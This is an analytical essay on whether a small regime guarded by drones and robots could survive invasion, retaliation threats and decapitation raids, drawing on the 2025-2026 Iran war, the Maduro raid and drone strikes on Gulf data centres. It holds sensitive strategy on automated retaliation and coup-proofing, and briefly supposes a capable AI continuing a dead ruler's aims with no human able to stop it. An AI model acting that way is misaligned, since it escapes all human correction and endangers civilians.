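The best-known plan to stop an invasion with massed drones is the American plan for defending Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Drones in the air and at sea would make the crossing miserable for about a month, giving other American forces time to arrive.

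Building the drones has been difficult. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous machines within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds. Taiwan's defence ministry said in July 2025 that it planned to buy nearly 50,000 drones over the next two years. That is half the example state's stock, though Taiwan has more than twice as many people.

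Wargames suggest that drones would help but would not be enough. Valerie Insinna reported in *Defense News* in 2021 that the US Air Force had repelled a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in a wargame the previous autumn. It used drones as a grid of sensors to find targets, along with a new fighter and cargo planes that dropped guided weapons. The American side confined the Chinese to one part of the island, with heavy losses. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Mark Cancian and colleagues ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China usually failed, but it won when Taiwan fought alone. Long-range anti-ship missiles did much of the damage, and the American side ran out of its best ones within about a week.

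Neither exercise tested a defence without people, since Taiwanese troops had to contain the Chinese who got ashore. The sea also made the defenders' task easier. Ships lack the cover that trees give ground forces, and they bring an army ashore in waves, which greatly favours the defender under Lanchester's law. Ukraine had hardly any navy, but it used naval drones and missiles to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. A small regime on an island would therefore be harder to invade than the example state, whose neighbour can attack by land.

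### A network that looked strong

Before June 2025, Iran appeared to have formidable air defences. It had spent two decades buying Russian systems, including four batteries of S-300 missiles, and building its own, which it advertised as a threat to the best American and Israeli aircraft. Within days of the war starting that month, Israel said it had full control of the air. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* reports that Iran's defences shot down only one Israeli drone and probably one American cruise missile.

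The defences failed for several reasons:

- Israel had been weakening them since April 2024. It struck the radar of one S-300 battery that month, and most of the S-300 sites were empty after further strikes in October.
- The parts did not work together well. The early-warning radars, derived from old Soviet designs, were poorly connected to the newer missile batteries, so operators had to pass data from one system to the other. This cost time, and it mattered most against stealth aircraft, which Iran relied on those radars to detect.
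- Israel destroyed more early-warning radars in the opening strikes and then overwhelmed what remained.

Shortly before the war, analysts at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, had identified the poor connections from footage of a single command centre. But Iran's neighbours and many outside observers had overestimated the network. Overestimating a state's defences can help deter an attack for years, but it gives no protection once an enemy discovers how weak they are. American forces also overcame Venezuela's air defences in 2026.

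An automated regime might avoid the second of these faults, because one design team could build the sensors, weapons and software to work together. It would be more exposed to the other two. Its rivals could test its defences with small attacks and study how the machines reacted, and if the drones depended on a few sensors or computing sites, an attacker would know what to target first. The ruler might not learn about these weaknesses in time. Human officers hide bad news from dictators to protect their careers. Software has no such motive, but it can only report faults that someone has designed it to detect.

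### How long would the machines last?

Ukraine expects to make ten million drones a year, which is about 27,000 a day, or 39 for each mile of front. If the ruler of the example state used drones at that rate per mile along 100 miles of border, his 100,000 would last less than four weeks. If he kept half of them back to control the population, the rest would last less than two weeks. Ukraine sends some of its drones deep into Russia and stores others, so it uses fewer than 39 a day per mile at the front. But even at a quarter of that rate, the ruler's whole stock would run out in about three and a half months.

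To keep up the full rate, he would need to make 1.4 million drones a year, one for every seven inhabitants. This is possible, since Ukraine makes at least as many per person, but Ukraine has allies, imported parts and a large territory to hide its workshops in.

Expensive defences run out even faster. Israel and the United States stopped most of the roughly 500 missiles that Iran fired in June 2025, but American forces used more than 150 interceptors of one type, at up to $12.7 million each. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that this was about a quarter of all those bought since 2010. Replacing them would take four years at the rate of 37 a year planned for the 2026 budget year. If two rich countries came close to exhausting some of their stocks in twelve days, a small regime could not expect to shoot down missiles for long. Cheaper measures, such as concrete shelters, might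 serve it better. In an earlier attack, 32 Iranian missiles got through to one Israeli airbase without damaging any aircraft, partly because of such shelters.

Repair takes people and standard parts. Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, but Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, reports that the robots are hard to operate at scale because their many manufacturers lack common standards. A single ruler could avoid this by ordering one design, but then every machine would have the same weaknesses. His thousand or so technicians would also have to work faster in wartime, possibly under bombardment.

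Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. Both armies in Ukraine get around this with drones that trail an optical fibre, or with software that steers the last part of the attack. The fibre limits how far the drone can fly, and decoys can fool the software. Jamming would most hurt a ruler who insisted on approving attacks centrally, because machines built to attack only with approval would stop when they lost contact.

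The size of the country matters too. A kill zone 20 miles deep takes up little of Ukraine, whose factories and command posts can mostly stay beyond it. The Gambia is at most about 30 miles wide, so an enemy on its border could reach almost everything in it with short-range drones. A regime there would have no safe place to repair machines and no room to retreat. A small country would have a shorter front to defend only if its neighbours did not surround it.

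### An ordinary army and one with better AI

The example state's neighbour would attack with human soldiers and no advantage in AI. Its best approach might be to make the ruler use up his drones on decoys and small attacks before it sent in many troops. This would take weeks or months, and people would be killed. The neighbour would also need enough drones of its own to stop the ruler from replacing the ones he lost. A democratic government might lose public support before the ruler ran out of drones. If he had a large stock, working factories and terrain that forced attackers onto a few roads, he would have a good chance of deterring such an invasion.

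Under the square law, better AI that made each of the distant power's 10,000 robots twice as effective would help only as much as having 41% more of them. The distant power would gain far more by using its AI to disable the ruler's machines before the battle. If it knocked out half of his 4,000 robots, the remaining 2,000 would have to be (10,000 ÷ 2,000)² = 25 times as effective as the attackers to break even. A lead in AI is therefore most dangerous to the ruler if it lets an enemy find a flaw that many of his machines share. If no such flaw exists, or if he can repair it within hours, the distant power must fight through the rest of his force, and its lead may be worth less than having more robots.

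The two states could also divide the work. Vivaldi succeeded by first eliminating the enemy's drones and then sending in soldiers. The distant power could eliminate the drones remotely, and the neighbour could supply the troops to hold the ground. Each would do the part it could do most easily, though the neighbour would still take most of the casualties and might want compensation.

A regime that led the world in AI could disable much of an invader's force before the fighting started. Outside states that depended on automated weapons of their own would be the most vulnerable.

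## Could the regime deter attack by threatening to hit back?

A ruler whose drones could not stop an invasion might still deter one by threatening to hurt the attacker. The best recent test of such a threat is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026.

### What a threat of retaliation needs

To deter an attack this way, the ruler must be able to do damage that the attacker cares about. Enough of his weapons must survive the attacker's first strike, along with a way to give them orders. The attacker must also believe that the ruler would use them, or at least see an unacceptable risk that he might, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop*.

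A weakness in any one of these can ruin the threat. In the earlier example, a distant power that attacked with robots expected to gain 5 units from removing the ruler, because he could not hurt it at home. Suppose he now buys long-range missiles that could do 40 units of damage there. If half of them would survive a first strike, and the distant power sees a 50% chance that he would fire them, the expected damage is 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10 units. That exceeds the 5 units it would gain, so it would not attack. If it could destroy four-fifths of the missiles first, the expected damage would fall to 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 units, and it would attack.

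The ruler's threat to hit back is most believable when the attacker means to remove him, since he then has little to lose by carrying it out. He has more reason to respond mildly to a limited strike, to avoid provoking a bigger one. Iran responded mildly to limited strikes for two years, and its enemies may have wrongly concluded that it would respond the same way to an attempt to remove its rulers.

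### The attack on Iran

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. The two governments were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme when American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and many of its top commanders. President Trump said the aim was regime change and called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

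Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War*, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack. They used a system called Maven, which includes Anthropic's model Claude, to find and rank targets. By the April ceasefire they had destroyed more than 13,000.

The Iranian state kept working without its leader. An interim council took over on 1 March, and a week later Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. Israel continued to kill senior officials, including Ali Larijani, the head of the national security council, on 17 March.

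Iranian units began firing back within hours of the first strikes, before there was a successor to give orders. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, attribute this to the mosaic defence, a doctrine that Iran's Revolutionary Guards formalised in 2005. It spreads command among many subordinate officers so that the force can keep fighting after an enemy kills its leaders.

Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first week, according to Feldstein. The British foreign secretary said in a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 17th March 2026* (2026) that Iran had attacked 13 countries by 17 March and that air defences had intercepted the vast majority of its weapons. By the ceasefire Iran had fired over 1,300 missiles and made more than 4,400 drone attacks. Its drone attacks therefore fell from nearly 300 a day in the first week to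 about 75 a day afterwards, either because it was losing launch sites or because it was saving weapons for better targets.

The weapons that got through hit at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment, including a $300 million radar in Jordan that guided missile defences and a $540 million command aircraft parked in Saudi Arabia. They also hit more than eighty energy facilities and stopped 17% of Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports. Feldstein thinks Russian help with targeting probably made the drones more accurate over time.

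Iran's most powerful response was to close the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf states ship their oil. Iran used mines, drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles. The price of oil passed $100 a barrel in March and peaked at $126 in April, according to The Irish Times' *Trump warns of ‘massive attack’ if Iran fails to negotiate* (2026).

### Ceasefires that did not hold

The United States, Israel and Iran announced a ceasefire on 7 April, shortly before a deadline Trump had set, as Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) describes. The ceasefire was supposed to reopen the strait, but Iran soon resumed its blockade, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports after peace talks failed. On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades. Oil fell to $71 at the start of July.

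A week later Iran attacked three tankers in the strait. Trump declared the deal over, American forces hit around 90 targets in one night, and Iran attacked Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, according to Alliance News' *Opening Strait of Hormuz to shipping is "priority" for UK government*. Iran reportedly rejected an American ceasefire proposal on 23 July. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026) treats the rejection as part of a full resumption of the war.

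At the end of August, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was still disrupted and the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026). By early November the two governments were negotiating quietly, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026), but by December the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two sides still exchange strikes, though less intensely than in March. The United States is again blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claims control of the strait. Between 4 and 6 December a British maritime agency recorded six incidents involving tankers in the area and classed five as attacks.

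### How many people died in Iran

Published death tolls for Iran range from about 1,700 to more than 7,600, mainly because they include different groups of people. HRANA, a US-based human rights group, had documented 3,636 deaths by 7 April: 1,701 civilians, 1,221 military personnel and 714 people it could not classify. Feldstein's figure of at least 1,700 dead matches HRANA's count of civilians alone. The Iranian health ministry's total of 3,528 is close to HRANA's total.

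Higher estimates include many more soldiers. Hengaw, a Norway-based group, estimated that at least 6,620 members of Iran's forces had died by 8 April, and the Israeli army claimed in mid-March to have killed over 6,000 Revolutionary Guards. HRANA believes its military figure is much too low, because it has little access to bases and mostly learns about senior officers and people who died in cities. If HRANA's civilian count and Hengaw's military count are both roughly right, more than 8,000 people had died in Iran by the ceasefire.

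Iran's retaliation killed far fewer people. About 100 Israelis and Americans have died in the war, and fewer than 80 people have died in the Gulf states that Iran attacked. Most of the harm Iran inflicted was economic.

### The threat failed, but the retaliation helped

Iran's threat to retaliate did not prevent the attack. The United States and Israel knew that Iran had thousands of missiles and drones, but they seem to have misjudged how it would use them. Shuker and Milburn cite two officials who said that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, although the American military had for decades considered a closure the main risk of such a war.

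Iran's earlier restraint may have contributed to the mistake. In 2024 it answered Israeli attacks with measured waves of missiles, and after the American strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025 it avoided a response that might have led to a regional war. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) says that some observers took this for hesitation or weakness, when Iran was holding weapons back and studying its enemies' defences. Such restraint may leave a government better prepared for the next war, but it also makes that war more likely.

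One failure can't show how often such threats work, because successful ones leave little evidence. The risk to the strait may have helped deter an American attack for many years before 2025.

The United States attacked Iran again in July 2026, even though it knew by then what Iranian retaliation was like. It hit only about 90 targets in a night, compared with over 1,000 on the first day of the war. Fear of retaliation may have limited the new strikes, but they may also have been smaller because American weapons stocks were low or because few important targets remained.

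Retaliation probably helped Iran's regime survive. It made continuing the war more damaging and frightened some of the countries whose bases the United States needed. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia closed their airspace to American military aircraft after Iran struck an Emirati oil terminal. Saudi Arabia then refused to support an American plan to escort tankers through the strait, even after Trump intervened personally, and the United States shelved the plan. But attacking its neighbours was risky for Iran, because the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain struck back.

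It also helped the regime that nobody invaded and that American planners had largely run out of high-value targets by April, according to Feldstein. Chatham House stresses that the security services stayed disciplined and that opposition movements can be reluctant to mobilise while foreigners are bombing their country. Retaliation explains the behaviour of the Gulf states better than it explains the loyalty of Iran's own forces.

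The example state's ruler could copy part of this strategy. If he threatened the neighbour's towns, the neighbour might refuse to let the distant power use its airfields. That alone could eliminate the distant power's small expected gain. But he has no strait to close, and damage to one neighbour would not raise fuel prices for the distant power's voters.

### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

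Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone costs $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor costs about $3.7 million, and defenders normally fire two at each target, so stopping a drone this way costs about $7.4 million, or 150 to 370 times the drone's price. Feldstein quotes lower ratios from Arthur Erickson, who runs a drone manufacturer: 10 to one at best for the defenders, and perhaps 60 or 70 to one. The difference may be because defenders also shoot down drones with cheaper weapons.

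Multiplying these prices by the numbers fired gives a rough idea of the total costs:

| Weapons | Number | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian drones, up to the ceasefire | 4,400 | $20,000 to $50,000 | $0.09 to $0.22 billion |
| Iranian missiles, up to the ceasefire | 1,300 | $1 million to $2 million | $1.3 to $2.6 billion |
| Patriot interceptors, first days only | 800 | $3.7 million | $3.0 billion |

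The Patriots that the Gulf's defenders used in the first days therefore cost more than everything Iran fired in over five weeks. Missiles account for more than 90% of Iran's spending in this estimate. They give Iran less of a cost advantage than drones do, since two Patriots fired at a missile cost only about four to seven times as much as the missile itself.

Even so, spending $7.4 million on interceptors to save a $300 million radar makes sense, whatever the drone cost. Running low on interceptors is a more serious problem for rich countries than paying for them, as it was in June 2025.

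Drones also don't need to get through very often. The example state's ruler could buy 1,000 long-range drones for $20 million to $50 million. If one in ten reached its target, he could expect about 100 hits, at $200,000 to $500,000 each. This advantage might not last, because Ukraine has developed much cheaper ways to shoot down drones. Its president visited three Gulf states during the war, probably in part to promote them. If stopping a drone cost no more than building one, the ruler would have to outspend his enemies to overwhelm them.

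### Who gained from the war?

In July, Shuker and Milburn thought that Iran had won. The United States and Israel had wanted it to collapse or surrender, while Iran only needed to survive. After months of fighting, the United States had dropped its demand that Iran give up its enriched uranium, and the June memorandum promised sanctions relief before Iran had to settle the hard issues. Chatham House agreed that the United States had not achieved its aims, but expected further rounds of fighting rather than an Iranian victory.

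Iran's losses support a much gloomier reading. By May the war had done $270 billion of damage to its economy, equal to 57% of a year's output, and destroyed most of its navy. The Pentagon put US military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November, less than 0.2% of annual US output. The sanctions relief in the memorandum also looks less valuable now that the agreement has collapsed and the blockade is back.

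Estimates of Iran's remaining weapons are uncertain. Shuker and Milburn say that its missile stock fell from about 2,500 to between 1,000 and 1,200, and its usable launchers from about 480 to 100. Since Iran fired over 1,300 missiles, these figures would mean that its enemies destroyed very few on the ground, unless it built new ones during the war. Feldstein gives a higher starting range of 2,500 to 4,000, in which case more could have been destroyed on the ground. He also cites intelligence reports that Iran had regained the use of most of its launchers by May.

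Iran's government came out of the war better than the country did. It kept power and showed that it could seriously harm the world economy, but few leaders would choose this outcome in advance. Khamenei did not survive, and losing the ruler would matter even more to a small regime, which might have no successor able to command its automated forces.

### Would automatic retaliation be more believable?

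Iran could hit back without Khamenei because it had commanders across the country who were willing to fight. If a strike killed the example state's ruler, his ten aides might prefer to bargain for their lives. An attacker who expected this would fear retaliation less. The ruler could try to solve this by programming his machines to retaliate automatically if he died or lost contact with them.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the logic with a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the car wins, because his opponent knows he can no longer swerve. The Soviet Union built something similar for nuclear war, known as Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer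 in a protected bunker, who would still make the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing human control over the launch makes a nuclear threat more convincing. In their hypothetical scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Participants first read a version with a vague warning, then one in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon. For some versions of the explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and for others a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

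The first two studies used members of the British public, each of whom saw only one of the explicit threats. The second study left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which made it a harder test. The third used members of the British parliament, who saw both explicit threats in random order.

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
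|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the human-controlled one. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear attack at just under 40% in both cases, but were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

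Making the threat explicit had more consistent effects than automating it. In the first study, 35% of people thought a nuclear attack was likely after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also increased the public's support for military spending, which was a drawback for Russia.

These experiments tested nuclear threats, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional ones to future research. Automation may add less to a conventional threat. People have good reason to doubt that a human would use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed alliance, because doing so could be suicidal. A threat to fire drones at an invader is much easier to believe. The aggressor in the experiments was also protecting its conquest, while a small regime would be defending itself, which makes a threat more believable even without automation.

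The ruler would also have to convince other states that the system was real. Participants in the experiments read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on. But outsiders could not easily check whether the software contained a hidden way to cancel the attack, and the ruler would be wary of letting them inspect it. So automation would probably help him most by ensuring his weapons could still fire after his death, and much less by proving he was serious.

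A regime that inherited nuclear weapons could deter most attacks, because very few gains from attacking would be worth the damage it could do in return. Some analysts think an attacker with a large lead in AI could weaken this protection, for example by finding the submarines that carry the missiles.

### Retaliation by mistake

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning on. If the system had been able to retaliate by itself, it might have started a nuclear war. A mistaken launch of conventional drones would do less damage, but it could still provoke the invasion the drones were meant to deter.

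If an automatic retaliation system has a 1% chance each month of mistaking something else for an attack, it has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of retaliating by mistake at least once in ten years. Requiring two independent warning systems to agree would cut the monthly risk to 0.01% and the ten-year risk to about 1%. But if each system detects 90% of real attacks, both would detect only 81% of them, so the threat would become less reliable. The two systems also might not be independent, since bad weather, a hacker or a shared software fault could fool both.

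The danger of a mistaken strike could give other states a new reason to attack. In the earlier example, the neighbour expected to lose 5 units by attacking with robots, partly because the ruler could do 30 units of damage to its towns. If leaving him in power also meant a 70% chance of suffering that damage by mistake, removing him would be worth another 0.7 × 30 = 21 units. With a 50% chance of success, the neighbour's expected gain would rise from −5 to 5.5, and it would attack. Automation would preserve deterrence only if it also raised the damage the neighbour expected from a deliberate response by more than 5.5 units.

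People make such mistakes too. On 2 March a Kuwaiti pilot accidentally shot down three American fighters. ABC News reports that an American F-16 pilot had to eject on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. These errors did not start new wars, because the forces involved were on the same side and could work out what had happened. An automatic system might respond to a similar accident near the border before anyone had time to explain it.

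The system might also hit the wrong country. If the distant power secretly hacked the ruler's machines while the neighbour was holding a military exercise, the system could easily blame the neighbour. Hackers might also set it off deliberately. In wargames that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so.

Requiring a person to approve each attack helps only if that person has time to think. Feldstein reports that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes had as little as twenty seconds to approve a target suggested by an AI program that was wrong about 10% of the time. People also tend to trust computers too much, so an officer in Petrov's position might not overrule one.

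A safer system would wait several hours before firing, so that the ruler, or whoever was left, could check whether an attack had really happened. Iran kept firing for more than five weeks, which suggests that a conventional arsenal spread over many hidden sites does not need to respond within minutes. But waiting would also give a real attacker more time to find the launchers, and a ruler with only a few of them might not accept that risk.

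## Could a raid or air strike remove the ruler or disable the machines?

An outside state might try to remove a country's ruler in one night instead of occupying the country. The United States did this on 3 January 2026, when its troops captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him to a warship. The raid followed months of preparation and took about two and a half hours, but Maduro's government survived it.

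### The capture of Maduro

The CIA had a team in Venezuela from August 2025, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro*. It also had stealth drones overhead and a human source who could get close to Maduro. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said the United States learned where Maduro lived and travelled, what he ate and what pets he kept. Special forces practised on a model of his safe house, while the Pentagon gathered a dozen ships and more than 15,000 personnel in the region. *Here’s what we know in the wake of Operation Absolute Resolve* (Schogol, 2026) reports that everything was in place by early December, but the weather was not good enough until 2 January.

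That night more than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases and ships. Some attacked or jammed Venezuela's air defences, and parts of Caracas lost power. Helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. and came under fire. One was damaged but kept flying. Maduro ran for a room with a heavy steel door but could not close it in time. By 4:29 a.m. the Americans had flown him out over the sea.

CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, an analysis of satellite images by a Washington think tank, found that the aircraft hit just enough of Venezuela's radars and missile batteries to open a corridor for the helicopters. Some of the batteries stood in the open without camouflage. At Fort Tiuna, the military complex where Maduro was reportedly staying, American forces also destroyed what seem to have been the vehicles of a mechanised unit. Such a unit could have overrun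 the raiders, a little over 200 special forces troops with no heavy weapons.

Trump (2026), in *Statement on U.S. Action in Venezuela*, said the defenders knew the Americans were coming, while Caine said the Americans had kept the element of surprise. Both could be right, because the defenders could see the build-up for months without knowing the date of the attack.

No Americans died and seven were wounded. Venezuela's government first announced 100 deaths and later lowered the count to 83, including 47 Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cubans, according to Vanguard's *US strike against Maduro killed 47 Venezuelan soldiers* (2026). CSIS put the total at about 75. Airwars, a group that monitors deaths in war, published the names of 43 of the Venezuelan soldiers.

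### A new president but the same government

Trump announced that the United States would "run the country" until a proper transition. Two days later Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In late October she promised elections but set no date, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026). In mid-November she was still in office and did not know whether she would run, Mann reported in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026).

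The raid did change the government's behavior. Rodríguez opened the oil industry to private companies and released more than 600 political prisoners, and the United States took control of the country's oil revenue. Trump had warned other Venezuelan leaders that what happened to Maduro could happen to them.

Washington may have wanted to keep the rest of the government in place. American aircraft spared the army's headquarters and the navy's ships, and CSIS suggests the administration may already have decided to work through the existing government and needed the army to keep order. An Israeli defence-industry source told The Jerusalem Post much the same. The raid is therefore good evidence that a strong state can remove a ruler, but it provides little evidence about whether the same force could have removed his regime.

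### What follows the death of an autocrat

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) to study what difference a leader's death makes. Comparing countries before and after an assassination would be misleading, because assassins often strike when a country is already in turmoil. But once someone has fired a gun or planted a bomb, luck often decides whether the leader dies. In 1939, for example, a bomb went off in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left.

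In "Hit or Miss?" (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken counted 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main comparison used the 251 attempts in which the attacker used the weapon, and a little under a quarter of these succeeded. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. The assassination of a democratic leader had no comparable effect. Successful assassinations also seemed to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened large wars.

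Part of the 13-point gap may come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives one may tighten his control. The attackers were also mostly individuals or domestic groups, and people may react differently when a foreign air force kills their ruler. Iran replaced Ali Khamenei within about ten days and kept fighting, even though the war killed most of its senior leaders, as Feldstein notes.

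For a small regime, the finding could point either way. One man's death should matter most where he holds the most power. But an autocrat's death can lead to democracy only if other people, such as officers, ministers or opposition leaders, can take over and choose a different course. In the example state, the ruler would have removed most of these people from power, and his death would not cause his machines to switch sides.

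### Finding and reaching a ruler with few people around him

A ruler guarded by machines has few insiders for a foreign intelligence service to recruit. Suppose each person who knows where he sleeps has a 1% chance of agreeing to spy on him. If 200 guards and servants know, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only his ten aides know, the chance is about 10%. He could also watch ten people much more closely than 200.

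But outsiders might not need a human source. The ruler would probably use cameras, microphones and phone records to watch his aides, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into that system could watch him too. If he kept himself out of its records to avoid this, his guards might not recognize him.

Automated guards would react faster than Maduro's did. CSIS says that jamming, and possibly hacking, degraded Venezuela's command system so badly that it didn't respond until it was too late. Drones could launch as soon as a sensor detected a helicopter, if the ruler didn't require his approval first.

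Suppose 1,000 drones are within range of the ruler's residence, a tenth of them take off in time, and one in twenty of those hits something. That would be five hits. A large transport helicopter can carry more than 30 soldiers, so a single hit on one could kill more soldiers than the United States lost in Mogadishu. Jamming might cut the rate to one in a hundred, or one hit, but even that could be enough to make a government hesitate. Bombing the residence from a distance would be much safer for the attacker.

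A raid can take the ruler alive, and he might be the only person with the password needed to order the machines to stop. If an air strike killed him, that password might be lost. An outside state could offer a captured ruler his life, or a comfortable exile, in return for giving the order.

Removing the whole ruling circle would be difficult, even though it has only eleven members. If an attacker has an independent 80% chance of killing or capturing each member, the chance of getting all eleven is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%. The odds would be much better if all eleven were in one building, so the ruler has good reason never to gather them.

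### What the machines might do without him

If a raid or air strike removed the ruler, his machines could stop, obey an heir or carry on with their last orders, depending on how he had set them up. This is an inference, because no automated regime has ever lost its ruler.

The ruler could set the machines to shut down unless he confirmed his orders once a day. Any enemy who captured him would then disarm the country within a day, but the rule would protect him from his aides, because killing him would leave them all without protection and give none of them control of the machines. A ruler who feared his aides more than foreign armies might choose it.

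The economist Gordon Tullock argued in his 1987 book *Autocracy* that naming an heir is dangerous for a dictator because it gives the heir a reason to get rid of him. Automated forces could increase that danger, since an heir might need only a password to control them, whereas he would have to win over human soldiers.

The ruler could reduce this danger by dividing the password. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a secret among several people so that any chosen number of them can recover it together, while any smaller group learns nothing. If k of his ten aides are needed to take command after his death, a plot against him needs k members. An attacker who has removed the ruler must also kill or capture 11 − k aides to leave the machines without a commander.

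| Aides needed to take command | Aides a plot against him needs | Aides an attacker must also remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to 11, so, as with older forms of coup-proofing, every step that protects the ruler from his aides makes his regime easier for foreigners to destroy. The surviving aides would also have to agree with each other, and a foreign government could offer one of them a large reward for refusing.

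If an heir did take command, the result might resemble Venezuela's. He could give the outside state what it wanted, such as oil or an end to a weapons programme, while keeping the machines. If the outside state cared only about those concessions, it might accept this.

If the ruler were killed, machines with standing orders might keep enforcing a curfew and firing at anything that crossed the border, with nobody able to surrender on their behalf. Simple machines would stop when they ran out of charged batteries or spare parts, but they could last much longer if robots did the charging and repairs. A very capable AI might also make new plans to serve the dead ruler's aims, in which case killing every human member of the regime would not end it.

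The ruler would benefit from keeping outsiders unsure which of these arrangements he had chosen. An attacker might strike if it expected the machines to stop, but if it feared they would carry on or retaliate, it would also have to prepare for an invasion. However, his aides would be equally unsure, and might panic or turn on each other if he disappeared.

The machines would also need a way to determine whether the ruler was gone before they accepted an heir. Waiting a week would give an attacker a week in which nobody could give the machines new orders, but if they waited only an hour, a broken radio link could put an aide in control of the country while the ruler was still alive.

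### The Gulf's data centres in March 2026

An outside state could also attack the computers that run the regime's AI. The best evidence comes from Iranian drone attacks on Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

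Drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates at the start of March, and another drone landed close to one in Bahrain. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from putting out fires (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

AWS groups its data centres into zones, and zones in the same area are supposed to back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this design protects customers against a fire or power cut in one zone. The drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so customers who relied only on neighbouring zones for backup lost their services.

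The repairs took far longer than AWS first expected. AWS initially estimated several hours, then at least a day, according to 404 Media. By 3 March it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). In April a second Bahraini zone failed, taking AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. Kantrowitz saw an internal message advising employees to give both regions lower priority (*Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*, 2026). At the end of April AWS said that restoring the Emirati region would take several more months (Developing Telecoms, *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*).

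On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. A few cheap drones had therefore disabled some large computing sites for more than six months.

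Most customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. AWS said most had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Dubai-based Careem moved overnight, according to daily.dev's summary of an Ars Technica article. The strikes also didn't stop the American bombing of Iran, which continued until the April ceasefire.

### How easily could the regime replace a computing site?

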